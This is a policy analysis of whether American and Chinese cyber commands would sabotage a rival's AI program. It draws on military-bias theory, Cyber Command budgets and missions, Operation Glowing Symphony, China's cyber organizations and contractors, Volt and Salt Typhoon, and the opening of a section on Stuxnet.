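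An official who decides that a rival's training run is itself a threat to be disrupted has therefore decided on preventive action, even if the paperwork calls it something else. The broader reading of the doctrine is dangerous because officials might not recognize that they are making this decision. A proposal to start a secret campaign against China's AI industry would alarm most cabinets, but a proposal to extend existing operations to one more network might not.

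## Whether cyber commands are biased toward action

American law gives a president several ways to order the sabotage of a rival's AI program, and US operators may already be inside its networks when the order comes. That doesn't mean the operators or their commanders would ask for the order. A long record of operations wouldn't prove a bias toward action either, because a cyber command may have had good reasons to carry them out.

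### Why soldiers were supposed to prefer attack

The theory that militaries lean toward attack comes mainly from studies of the First World War. By 1914 the European powers had adopted offensive strategies, although considerable evidence suggested that defenders had the advantage. Snyder, in *Ideology of the Offensive*, blamed this partly on the planners' organizational interests, such as their autonomy. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, described how civilian leaders and the public shared the armies' faith in attack. Barry Posen emphasized uncertainty, which an army can reduce by attacking, because it can then follow its own plan and make the enemy react. That reassures an organization that, in the Niskanen Center's summary of Posen, has few chances to practice realistically and exists to destroy another organization like itself.

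Militaries also try to expand their budgets, which grow faster if civilians believe that force solves problems. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) quotes a Japanese admiral who said in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

Van Evera nevertheless rejects the old charge that soldiers want war. He argues that militaries "seek to persuade civilians to buy force, not to use it". To do so, they exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of moving first, and civilians who believe them may then start a war. In his rough tally of cases, officers are not consistently hawkish. Israel's generals pressed for war in 1956 and 1967, but Germany's tried to restrain Hitler, and since 1945 American officers have been no more hawkish than American civilians.

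Cyber forces, too, want autonomy, money and status. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021) describes how American cyber experts fought to stop being a support function, which ranked below warfighting, and to open career paths to the highest commands. Breaking into an enemy's network looks more like warfighting than maintaining one's own does. But the experts also wanted the authority to order combat units to fix weaknesses in the units' networks, so their status didn't depend entirely on offense.

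Posen's argument about uncertainty fits cyber commands less well. An infantry division may go decades without meeting its enemy, whereas Cyber Command, according to Rudd, is in daily contact with hostile hackers. Its operators get plenty of realistic practice at entering foreign networks and staying there, but they have probably had much less at quietly ruining something as complicated as a large training run.

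Cyber operators also have different career options from most officers. Van Evera argues that militaries seek to grow partly because most officers can use their skills only there, so they prosper or suffer with their organization. Cyber operators, like doctors and lawyers, can find work elsewhere, and a Pentagon summary of personnel reforms for the Senate Armed Services Committee describes the departure of many of them as a problem.

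### Pressures peculiar to cyber operations

Intruders have a reason to use their access to a foreign network while it lasts. Unlike a tank in storage, that access may be gone tomorrow. It often depends on a software flaw, and when the manufacturer patches the flaw, the intruders can lose a year's work.

Sometimes that is the right decision. Suppose operators have a 10 percent chance of losing their access each month, and so a 53 percent chance of still having it after six months. Suppose also that their government now sees a 30 percent chance that the rival's program is a real threat, and will know by the end of those six months whether it is. If the strike would work equally well on either date, waiting gives up 47 percent of the benefit in the 30 percent of cases where the threat is real, or about 14 percent of the benefit overall. But it avoids a needless attack in the other 70 percent.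 Waiting is therefore better whenever a needless attack would do more than about a fifth as much harm as a justified one would do good.

A mistake may well do less harm than that if the target is a server that criminals use, but it would almost certainly do more if the target is a nuclear power's most prized technology. A deadline at the target, however, limits how long an attacker can usefully wait, no matter how secure the access is. If the rival will finish its model in four months, waiting six makes no sense.

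A command biased toward action would time its proposed attacks according to its own access to the target rather than the target's behavior. It would ask for permission when a patch was about to close that access, even though the laboratory had done nothing new. A command with sound judgment would sometimes let good access lapse unused, but outsiders can't count those cases because they aren't announced.

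How commanders measure success could also push them toward action. Jason Healey, who helped create a US cyber command in 1998, and Jack Snyder observe in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026) that cyber commanders' statements to Congress "brag about dozens of activities" but report no victories. They concede that the victories may be secret. Operations are also much easier to count than attacks that an adversary gave up on, so even an unbiased commander might report the number of operations. Evidence of bias would be stronger if the command kept repeating a type of operation after its own assessments had found it useless, or if promotions depended on how many operations an officer had run.

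Persistent engagement also gives cyber commands a theoretical reason to act, because it holds that a state that waits gives up the initiative. Healey and Snyder object that the theory has only one remedy if adversaries keep attacking, whatever their reason, which is to "defend forward harder". They see no obvious fall in hostile activity after eight years of the doctrine. One of the steepest declines on record was in Chinese theft of commercial secrets, and it followed sustained diplomatic pressure from the Obama administration.

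Supporters of the doctrine can reply that the attacks over those eight years would have been even worse without it, but no one can test that claim. In 2018, Healey proposed a better test, requiring Cyber Command to say in advance how long its approach should take to work and what would count as failure. If its commanders could not name any result that would lead them to operate less, that would be strong evidence of bias, even if the theory later turned out to be right.

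Cyber operations keep the attacker's own people safe, which makes them easier to justify legally but also removes one of the traditional reasons for military caution. Generals who expect to lose soldiers have a strong motive to ask whether an operation is necessary, and Van Evera quotes a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies". Cyber commanders have less to lose, although a failed attack can expose tools and access that took years to build.

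A planner can reasonably count low risk to personnel as an advantage, but an estimate that considered no other risk would be biased. China might retaliate for a sabotaged training run by attacking American power companies, hospitals or AI laboratories, none of which belong to Cyber Command. A proposal that described the danger to operators carefully and the danger to everyone else in a single sentence would be good evidence of bias.

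### What the American figures count

Rudd told Congress in April 2026 that Cyber Command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, up 25 percent from the year before, and that he expected more in 2026. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) notes that he didn't elaborate on the figures. They imply about 6,400 missions in 2024 and 22 a day in 2025, so a "mission" must often be fairly small. Rudd counted just over two dozen "hunt forward" deployments in 2025, in which teams looked for intruders on other countries' networks. It is unknown how many of the remaining missions damaged anything.

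In September Sutton said of cyber capabilities that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have". According to Otto, Sutton was describing a gap between what commanders request and what the force can deliver. Commanders have reason to ask for a lot if they give up nothing by asking, and a gap can reflect a small supply as well as a large demand. Sutton's example, denying an enemy its data as American forces go into a physical fight, is of cyber support for a battle someone has already decided to fight.

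The steepest increase is in the budget for AI. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the command's request for its AI program rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. The percentage is so large mainly because the program had only just started. According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*, the first $5 million was part of a $1.3 billion research and development plan, and the program followed a push from Congress. The command expects its AI spending to fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. This forecast cut of two-thirds suggests that the command does not simply want to grow.

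The program also treats AI as a tool rather than a target. It would pay for cloud services, access to language models at several levels of classification, and software that sifts intelligence, analyzes malware and tracks adversaries. Some of this spending is for offense. The budget documents mention automated planning and faster selection of targets "to increase operational throughput". Matishak (2026) found in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that the work is still disorganized. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one command official told him.

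All three figures concern the volume of work, which is a poor guide to whether an organization would take one enormous risk. To judge whether Cyber Command would press for sabotaging a Chinese AI program, one would want to know how often it has proposed damaging something that a nuclear-armed rival considers vital, and how often someone had to refuse. Neither number is public. The closest known case is probably the American attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, where the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has acknowledged that Cyber Command played a role. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attack was an open military strike that the president had ordered.

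### Watching or striking

An attacker who wrecks a computer can no longer spy on it. Even limited sabotage may alert the victim, who then searches the whole network and finds the attacker's other footholds. Intelligence agencies therefore always have a reason to oppose attacks, and that reason would be unusually strong for an AI program. A government that fears a rival's AI program needs above all to know how advanced the program is. Access that reveals this is most valuable when the government is most tempted to use it for sabotage. The access might also yield research that helps the government's own laboratories catch up.

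In the United States, one officer leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. Rudd, who holds both posts, argues that this lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". The arrangement could encourage restraint, because a commander who orders an attack must also explain the resulting loss of intelligence to the NSA's customers. It could equally let one person settle a dispute that two agency heads would have taken to the White House.

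Much may depend on who leads the command. Healey and Snyder point out that Rudd's predecessors came from signals intelligence, whose culture is "more watchful and wary", while Rudd comes from special operations, which they associate with a "bias-for-action". They see this as one more reason to expect the command to seek dominance. The concern is plausible, but an officer's career is weak evidence of what he would advise about attacking a nuclear power.

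The best-documented American dispute over whether to monitor an adversary's networks or attack them concerns Operation Glowing Symphony, a campaign that began in 2016 against the Islamic State's online media. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, reconstructed the planning from declassified documents. A military order of May 2016 created a task force to damage and destroy the group's networks, computers and phones. Nakasone, who later led Cyber Command, was its commander. The planners had a written concept by September 12 and received authorization on November 8. They also set measures of performance, to check whether operators had carried out the operation, and measures of effectiveness, to check whether it had changed anything.

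At least one government agency filed a formal "non-concur", or objection. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reported that senior Obama administration officials eventually resolved the disagreements, but by then the process had prevented Cyber Command from carrying out the operation as first designed. One former official described part of the argument as "a classic debate of collect vs destroy", since taking down Islamic State's propaganda could deprive allied services of intelligence they were quietly gathering from it. Cabinet officials also argued over whether to notify allies, particularly Germany, about attacks on servers in their territory. The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal* attributes a delay to an intervention by the National Security Council, which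 coordinates foreign and military policy for the president.

According to CyberScoop, the operators also struggled to collect data and vet targets, and in at least one case the adversary nearly discovered the operation. The procedures for keeping agencies that shared a target from interfering with one another were "too immature", according to a lessons-learned document released by the National Security Archive.

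Glowing Symphony went ahead anyway. U.S. Cyber Command judged in its *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* that the forces involved had successfully executed the operation according to plan, and the operation was still running the following July. English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly in November 2016 and did not recover as it had after earlier dips. Martelle treats this as an intriguing correlation.

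The episode shows that other agencies can slow a cyber command down and narrow what it does, even when the target is a terrorist group that almost everyone wants to attack. They would presumably resist an attack on a Chinese laboratory much harder. But the command also behaved as Van Evera's theory predicts. A review after 120 days said that, without "significant policy changes" from the defense secretary's office, Cyber Command was "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS". The command got those changes. Current and former officials told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony helped motivate NSPM-13, which also reduced the consultation required between agencies. The restraint in 2016 is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen today.

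### Restraint and scarcity

Cyber Command's caution before 2018 raises a similar difficulty. The Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* traces the command's origins to a task force that the Pentagon created in 1998 to guide the defense of its networks. In the command's early years, senior officers spoke about offense with more reserve than is usual in a military, apparently because of the influence of signals intelligence and the nuclear forces. Cato Institute data on cyber actions between 2000 and 2016 show few attacks by any country that aimed at a dramatic, decisive result.

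Some of this restraint was involuntary. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* says that offensive operations reportedly required presidential approval and coordination between agencies. McGhee (2016), whose title, *Liberating Cyber Offense*, shows that he wanted looser rules, wrote that the difficulties of conducting cyber operations frustrated "operators and commanders alike". Commanders who held back because they thought attacks unwise may still do so under looser rules. But if the White House made them hold back, the rise in missions since then is about what one would expect. Both explanations are probably true of some officers.

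A shortage of trained people limits the command, whatever its leaders want. Max Smeets, whose book *No Shortcuts* covers the difficulty of building military cyber forces, has stressed that they need many kinds of specialist. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) draws on his research and lists vulnerability analysts, malware developers, linguists and operators who work inside a target's network, among others. An attack on a training run would also require people who understand how large models are trained, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

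The Pentagon has made the shortage worse. Its summary for the Senate says that a skilled operator might spend three years in a critical post and then have to move to an unrelated job. Many left for private employers instead. A reform called CYBERCOM 2.0 offers longer tours, bonuses for expertise and better training, but Rudd still describes his forces as "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Another essay in War on the Rocks adds that organizational routines stifle the individual creativity that offensive operations require.

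Limited capacity mostly restricts what a command can do, but it may also affect what its leaders want. When requests already exceed capacity, leaders have no need to look for targets, and a long campaign against an AI laboratory would take their best people away from commanders who are planning for a war in the Pacific. A writer on retention in War on the Rocks once argued that offensive hacking had almost no legal equivalent in civilian life, so the work itself kept people in uniform, and they might leave if the command gave them too little of it. A command could then be tempted to run operations to keep its people, which would be a bad reason to attack anyone. That temptation has presumably faded now that there is more work than the force can handle, but it could return if AI tools let each team run more operations and so created spare capacity.

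### Who is pushing

Much of the recent pressure for action that outsiders can see comes from civilians. Sutton, a civilian, described her "one single priority" as building more capabilities "for the secretary and the president". Early in 2026, Ferren noted in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that senior officials had repeatedly emphasized hitting back at hostile hackers. Congress required Cyber Command to draw up a five-year AI plan before the command had requested any dedicated money for AI. Ash Carter, the civilian defense secretary during Glowing Symphony, later complained that Cyber Command had achieved too little against the Islamic State and that intelligence agencies had got in its way.

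Civilian officials disagree about whether to use cyber operations. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, President Trump once told his homeland security adviser, who favored such operations, that they would get him into a war. Military writers also ask for more freedom, but usually for operations unlike the sabotage of a rival's AI program. One essay in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon should let field commanders use cyberattacks as they use other weapons, but keep "strategic-level operations" under strict oversight. Sabotaging a rival's AI program would clearly be a strategic-level operation.

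The views of commanders and civilians are also hard to separate, because civilians get many of their ideas about cyberattacks from the people who carry them out. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, describes a growing consensus among American military leaders and policymakers that offense has the advantage in cyberspace, and regards this belief as a misperception. Van Evera's account of military influence could explain why both groups share it. He argues that militaries influence policy most where secrecy and technical complexity prevent anyone else from checking their claims, and few subjects are as secret or as technical as access to a foreign AI laboratory.

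Sabotage is therefore more likely to start with a president's request for options than with generals demanding an attack. A president who fears a rival's AI program but doesn't want to bomb anything will ask what else is available. Cyber Command will probably have something to offer, since its civilian superiors have spent years asking it for options short of war. It will also provide much of the estimate of whether the attack would work and stay hidden, and an organizational bias could do most of its damage by making that estimate too optimistic. President Kennedy reportedly said that he had to read the newspapers to find out what was happening in Vietnam, but a president couldn't learn from them whether malware would ruin a training run in Hangzhou. The people best able to challenge the estimate would be at the NSA, whose director would be the same officer offering the option.

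## How China organizes its cyber forces

China has published no equivalent of the American statutes on military cyber operations, and its commanders don't tell a legislature how many operations they run each year. Outsiders rely on a few official announcements, one large leak from a hacking company, and what foreign governments, security firms and scholars infer from the intrusions they find. Most claims about which Chinese organization does what are therefore inferences, and many come from the US government, which is not a neutral observer.

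| Organization | Answers to | Cyber work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Force | Central Military Commission | Military espionage, preparation for attack, attack | Official Chinese announcements for its place in the hierarchy; outside inference for its missions |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian government and the Communist Party | Foreign intelligence, including economic espionage | American indictments; leaked company files |
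| Ministry of Public Security | Civilian government and the Communist Party | Spying on critics abroad; passing software flaws to companies | American indictments; leaked company files; outside research |
| Contractors | Whichever agency is paying | Break-ins, stolen data, hacking tools, training | Leaked company files; American indictments |

### From the Strategic Support Force to the Cyberspace Force

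Until 2015, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, assigned cyber reconnaissance and cyberattack to separate departments of its General Staff. According to *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024), the first department also handled electronic intelligence, and the second electronic warfare. Xi Jinping's reforms that year moved both into the new Strategic Support Force, which also ran the military's satellites and eventually its communications. The force may have had as many as 250,000 people. Within it, a single lieutenant general commanded both the hackers who spied on foreign networks and those who would sabotage them. Using access gained for espionage to carry out sabotage presumably no longer required a handoff between departments.

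On April 19, 2024, Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its cyber department became the Cyberspace Force, its space department became the Aerospace Force, and its communications branch became the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's own networks. The PLA now has four services, including the army and navy, and four "arms", including the Cyberspace Force, according to the official announcement quoted in Mulvaney's *The PLA's New Information Support Force*.

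The arms report directly to the Central Military Commission, which CNA's *PLA Creates Aerospace, Cyber, and Information Support Forces* describes as the highest authority over China's armed forces. The commission belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi chairs it. Before the change, the commission's orders to the cyber units passed through the headquarters of the Strategic Support Force.

That headquarters may have had little authority in practice. China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) points out that its staff had the same official grade as the cyber department it was supposed to direct, and Dahm cites reports that the department already worked fairly independently. Still, the new structure makes it easier for a top leader to send an order directly to the unit that will carry it out, which observers of the PLA call "skip echelon" command.

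Nobody outside the leadership knows why Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. The defense ministry said the change was part of optimizing the PLA's structure, and Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, mentions lessons from Russia's failures in Ukraine. According to China Brief, the force was probably a temporary home for these units from the start, but the events of 2023 may have hastened its end. That year, its commander and a former chief of staff reportedly came under investigation for corruption, the US Air Force shot down a Chinese spy balloon, and Microsoft exposed intrusions into American infrastructure that analysts suspected the PLA of carrying out. If those intrusions did make Xi lose trust in the commanders, then getting caught has consequences inside the Chinese system, but this is speculation based on another guess.

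Analysts must also largely infer the Cyberspace Force's missions. The defense ministry has publicly spoken of defending China's networks. Since the force probably kept its predecessor's units, China Brief expects it to conduct espionage, offensive operations, strategic electronic warfare and "operational preparation of the battlespace". The last phrase closely resembles "preparation of the environment" in the American statute.

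### Two ministries and the companies they hire

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* describes it as responsible for counterintelligence at home and non-military intelligence abroad. The Ministry of Public Security runs law enforcement and guards against political threats, which has included hacking dissidents overseas. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* announced an earlier case that tied a group known as APT31 to the Ministry of State Security's economic espionage. This espionage is the closest of these agencies' known work to stealing from an AI company.

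Both ministries buy much of their hacking from private firms. The best evidence is a leak from one of them, i-Soon. On February 16, 2024, an anonymous user posted more than 570 of its files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They included contract records, staff lists, chat messages and logs from hacked telephone companies in Asia, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. Defense One (2024) noted that only a few of the clients in the files were military.

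The Associated Press found that the leaked files covered mostly Asian targets, such as India, Taiwan and Mongolia, and had little to do with the United States (Fortune, 2025). The American indictment of March 2025 also named the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Commerce Department and a state research university as victims. It alleges that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The defendants remain at large, so no court has tested these allegations.

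Prosecutors allege in the indictment that i-Soon sometimes hacked a victim on its own initiative and then looked for a ministry that would buy the data. HarfangLab, a security company, drew a similar conclusion from i-Soon's leaked files. A provincial bureau could therefore acquire data that nobody in Beijing had requested.

The state also collects software flaws that its hackers can use. Since 2021, companies operating in China have had to report any flaw within 48 hours of discovering it, and BfV says the reports flow into databases that the security agencies can search. As a junior partner of one database, i-Soon had to supply at least five new flaws a year. According to Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024), the Ministry of Public Security passes unfinished discoveries from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, to private firms, which develop them into usable attacks.

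A case from August 2026 suggests that i-Soon's shortage of military clients may not be typical. The Justice Department (2026) seized the domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, and attributed the platforms to a group employed by a company in Nanjing. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the US Senate. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the platforms' main users were the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and the FBI said the group also had customers outside the government. Beijing denied the American claims, according to *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

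If the affidavit is right, one contractor served both civilian intelligence and the military, so tracing an intrusion to the contractor's tools would not show which of them had ordered it. BfV similarly concludes from i-Soon that outsourcing makes individual operations harder to attribute.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that Sutton described to Congress, has spent years inside the networks of utilities, ports and other infrastructure. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date its first intrusions to mid-2021, on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with American bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft and the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed the group on the same day in May 2023. Microsoft judged, with only "medium confidence", that the hackers wanted to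 be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

By February 2024 the US government was more definite. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that Chinese hackers were pre-positioning themselves for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024, reproduced by the American Hospital Association). This inference about intent rests heavily on the choice of targets. A water utility has few secrets worth years of a foreign intelligence service's work, but disabling one would be useful at the start of a war.

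Even American documents don't always separate cyberespionage from cyberattack. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon accuses China of pre-positioning "cyberattack capabilities" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025), but the executive summary lists Volt Typhoon under "cyberespionage campaigns" (reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2025). Both labels fit what the hackers have visibly done, which is to gain access to networks and keep it.

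Volt Typhoon's link to China is more certain than which Chinese organization runs it. China Brief reports suspicions that the group belongs to the PLA. That would fit its campaign, which seems designed for war, but no Chinese document or leak confirms it.

Chinese officials have publicly denied responsibility for the intrusions and blamed a criminal gang, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. But at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese official linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Journal called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025), but most of the Americans present, who were not named, interpreted them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Foreign Ministry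 then rejected the Journal's story as a "distortion of facts", according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

If they interpreted it correctly, the hidden access benefited China before anyone used it. After the United States exposed the campaign, Chinese officials apparently found it useful to let the Americans worry. Ferren and colleagues write that such access is meant to provide leverage in peacetime as well as to cause havoc in a conflict.

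Volt Typhoon continued its campaign after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hacked devices that the group had been using to hide its traffic. The replacement network became public in October 2026. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the group links hacked home-office routers and other devices into a chain, uses it for about four hours, and then dismantles it. The group can build a new chain in under two minutes. Black Lotus Labs, the research team that found the network and named it Silent Train, has notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors, universities, and energy and water companies. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

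### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon targeted American telephone and internet companies, and the US government publicly attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers in October 2024. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the hackers obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company for its alleged part in the intrusions, so contractors seem to have been involved in this campaign too. China denied responsibility.

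The NSA and agencies from several allied countries later published technical guidance on a broader set of Chinese intrusions into telecommunications, government and military networks. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* lists Canada, Japan and New Zealand among the partners. The agencies were concerned about long-term access, which Volt Typhoon also sought.

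According to SecurityWeek, American officials regard Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, while Salt Typhoon resembles the spying that the United States itself does. Both came up at Geneva, but Volt Typhoon was the main subject. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats both as signs that China has moved from espionage to "strategic-level cyber effects". That is a reasonable description of Volt Typhoon, but as far as anyone has shown, Salt Typhoon was ordinary espionage, though very successful.

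Espionage could quickly become sabotage, because someone who can read a telephone company's traffic may also be able to interrupt it, and a crisis might give Beijing a reason to try. But a government that treated all such access as preparation for an attack would have to treat much of its own intelligence work the same way.

### What China accuses the United States of

China makes similar accusations against the United States. Two of them concern AI or infrastructure, and outsiders can do little to check either one.

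On January 27, 2025, a week after releasing its R1 model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" without naming a culprit. QAX, a Chinese security company, then traced attack traffic to internet addresses in the United States, and Chinese state media publicized the finding. An address is weak evidence of who is responsible, because attackers can hide where they are. Volt Typhoon works through hacked home and office routers, and QTRouter allegedly existed to make attacks appear to come from somewhere else. The reported attacks, floods of junk traffic and attempts to guess passwords, were also crude. They could make a chatbot temporarily unavailable but did not threaten the training of the next model.

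In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security made a more specific accusation, that the NSA had since 2022 been attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. By the ministry's account, the NSA first exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of smartphone to steal data from the center's staff. It then used stolen passwords to get into the center's computers, deployed 42 hacking tools, and tried to reach a high-precision timing system so that it could disable the system later. Power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on accurate time. The US government has not confirmed any of this, and the ministry is an intelligence service that itself hacks foreign governments.

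The ministry's story closely resembles the American account of Volt Typhoon. In both, foreign hackers gain hidden access to infrastructure that the rest of the country relies on but damage nothing, and the victim infers that they plan to do damage later. The ministry's story may be true. American law allows this kind of preparation, and it would be unusual for a military organization like Cyber Command to have done none. If Chinese leaders believe the story, they already think the United States pre-positions for sabotage, regardless of what American strategy documents say about stopping hackers at the source.

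### Preparation without a strike

Volt Typhoon has been inside American infrastructure for about five years, and no one has publicly tied it to a destructive attack. Hackers backed by Iran have been quicker to disrupt infrastructure. In July 2026, at least 12 American states reported attacks on the controllers that run water and wastewater systems, and some operators lost control of their equipment, according to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026). In August, Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. But Iran had recently been at war with the United States, so the difference reflects the two countries' circumstances more than their hackers' temperaments. China may intend to do the same in a war.

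Volt Typhoon's response to losing its hidden network in early 2024 is better evidence of how China's hackers operate. An organization inclined to attack before its access expired would have had strong reason to do so then, because the FBI was dismantling the network and American agencies were telling utilities how to find the intruders. Instead, the group rebuilt the network and kept going. This suggests that it has orders to be ready and expects to be able to replace what it loses. A steady supply of software flaws makes lost access easier to replace, which gives the group less reason to attack before losing it. But switching off American utilities would have risked war with a nuclear power, so even a very aggressive command might have held back, and the episode rules out little besides recklessness.

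Party control probably discourages commanders from acting alone. The Cyberspace Force answers to a commission that Xi chairs, and a general who started a confrontation with the United States without permission would likely face worse than dismissal. Purges have made officers more aware of that danger, so they are unlikely to propose an unauthorized attack on an American company. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes extensive purges across the military and the defense industry, even as the PLA continued to make progress toward its 2027 goals.

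Once Xi wants an attack, the same fear could keep officials from objecting. Other American agencies delayed and narrowed Glowing Symphony, but in Beijing an objection might look like disloyalty, and Xi's direct line to the cyber units leaves fewer people in a position to raise one. Commanders might also exaggerate what their malware could do, since officials everywhere tend to tell a powerful leader what he wants to hear. Centralized control therefore makes an attack that Xi hasn't ordered less likely, but it might make a badly judged order easier to carry out.

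Contractors are under much looser control, so unauthorized action is a more realistic worry. i-Soon had a commercial reason to break into anything a ministry might pay for, but it was selling information. A contractor can sell a stolen inbox, and the bureau that buys it can show it to superiors. Nobody can resell a ruined training run, and a contractor who damaged one without an order would create an international incident without being paid for it. Competition among contractors should therefore produce a great deal of spying and hardly any deliberate sabotage. A careless contractor could still crash a laboratory's servers by accident while copying files, or sell access to a military customer that might use it for sabotage.

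### A Chinese operation against an American AI laboratory

The Ministry of State Security seems the most likely Chinese organization to have already infiltrated an American AI laboratory. Its job includes collecting foreign economic secrets, and it can hire companies to do the hacking. With the right access, those hackers could also alter training data or corrupt a model's files. The Cyberspace Force would be more likely to carry out an attack on a data center's electricity or cooling, particularly if Volt Typhoon belongs to the PLA and has kept its access to energy companies.

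These assignments are inferences from what each organization has done before. No public evidence shows that any of them has planned to sabotage an AI laboratory, and the sectors in which Black Lotus Labs found Silent Train's victims don't include AI development as such. The shared contractor in Nanjing suggests that the agencies may not divide their work this neatly. One agency might carry out an attack using access that another agency's supplier had gained for espionage.

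A request to sabotage one of America's most valuable companies would almost certainly reach Xi, although China has published no rule requiring it. The 43 bureaus that hired i-Soon suggest that officials far down in the ministries often make decisions about espionage. But deliberately damaging such a company would be a decision about relations with the United States, perhaps about war, and it is hard to imagine a provincial bureau making it. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would have to approve an operation by the Cyberspace Force. A civilian ministry answers to the Party, which Xi also leads, rather than to the commission.

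Xi could also order the theft of American models, which would help China more directly than sabotage. Ferren and colleagues estimate that the United States leads in AI by only months. If the lead is six months and Chinese hackers copy the leading American model on the day its developer finishes it, China gets a model of that quality six months early. Delaying the American model by six months would give China nothing it can use, and would close the gap only if the other American laboratories are no further along than China. Washington would be furious about the theft, but it has lived with Chinese espionage for decades.

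Theft has limits as a way of catching up. China would need enough chips to run the stolen model for many users or to train a successor, and American export controls are meant to keep it short of them. A stolen model also starts falling behind newer ones immediately. If American AI systems were designing their own successors, as in the recursion Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a model stolen in March might be badly outdated by May, and the thieves would have to keep their access and steal again. Chinese leaders could conclude that copying no longer kept them close enough. They would then have a reason to use the same access to do damage, and unusually little time to decide.

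A government that is behind will probably try to steal the leader's model well before trying to sabotage it. Sabotage could still be the first forcible step, because theft isn't forcible. But successful theft would make the rival's lead less frightening and so weaken the motive for sabotage. While the United States remains ahead, it would gain less from copying a Chinese model, so American leaders might turn to sabotage sooner if they feared that China was about to overtake them.

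## Stuxnet: how it worked and how much it delayed Iran

No government has admitted sabotaging a rival's AI program, and no outsider has documented a clear case. Iran provides the best evidence on whether covert sabotage can delay a technology a state badly wants. Between about 2007 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged machinery at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet escaped detection for about three years, but experts' estimates of how long it delayed Iran range from two years to no time at all.

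### Breaking centrifuges slowly

Natanz enriched uranium with centrifuges, tall tubes that spin a uranium gas at supersonic speed to concentrate the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Low concentrations fuel power reactors, and high ones can be used in bombs. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. Its IR-1 centrifuges broke often even without sabotage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, who put the failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. A saboteur could therefore hide extra breakage among the ordinary failures.

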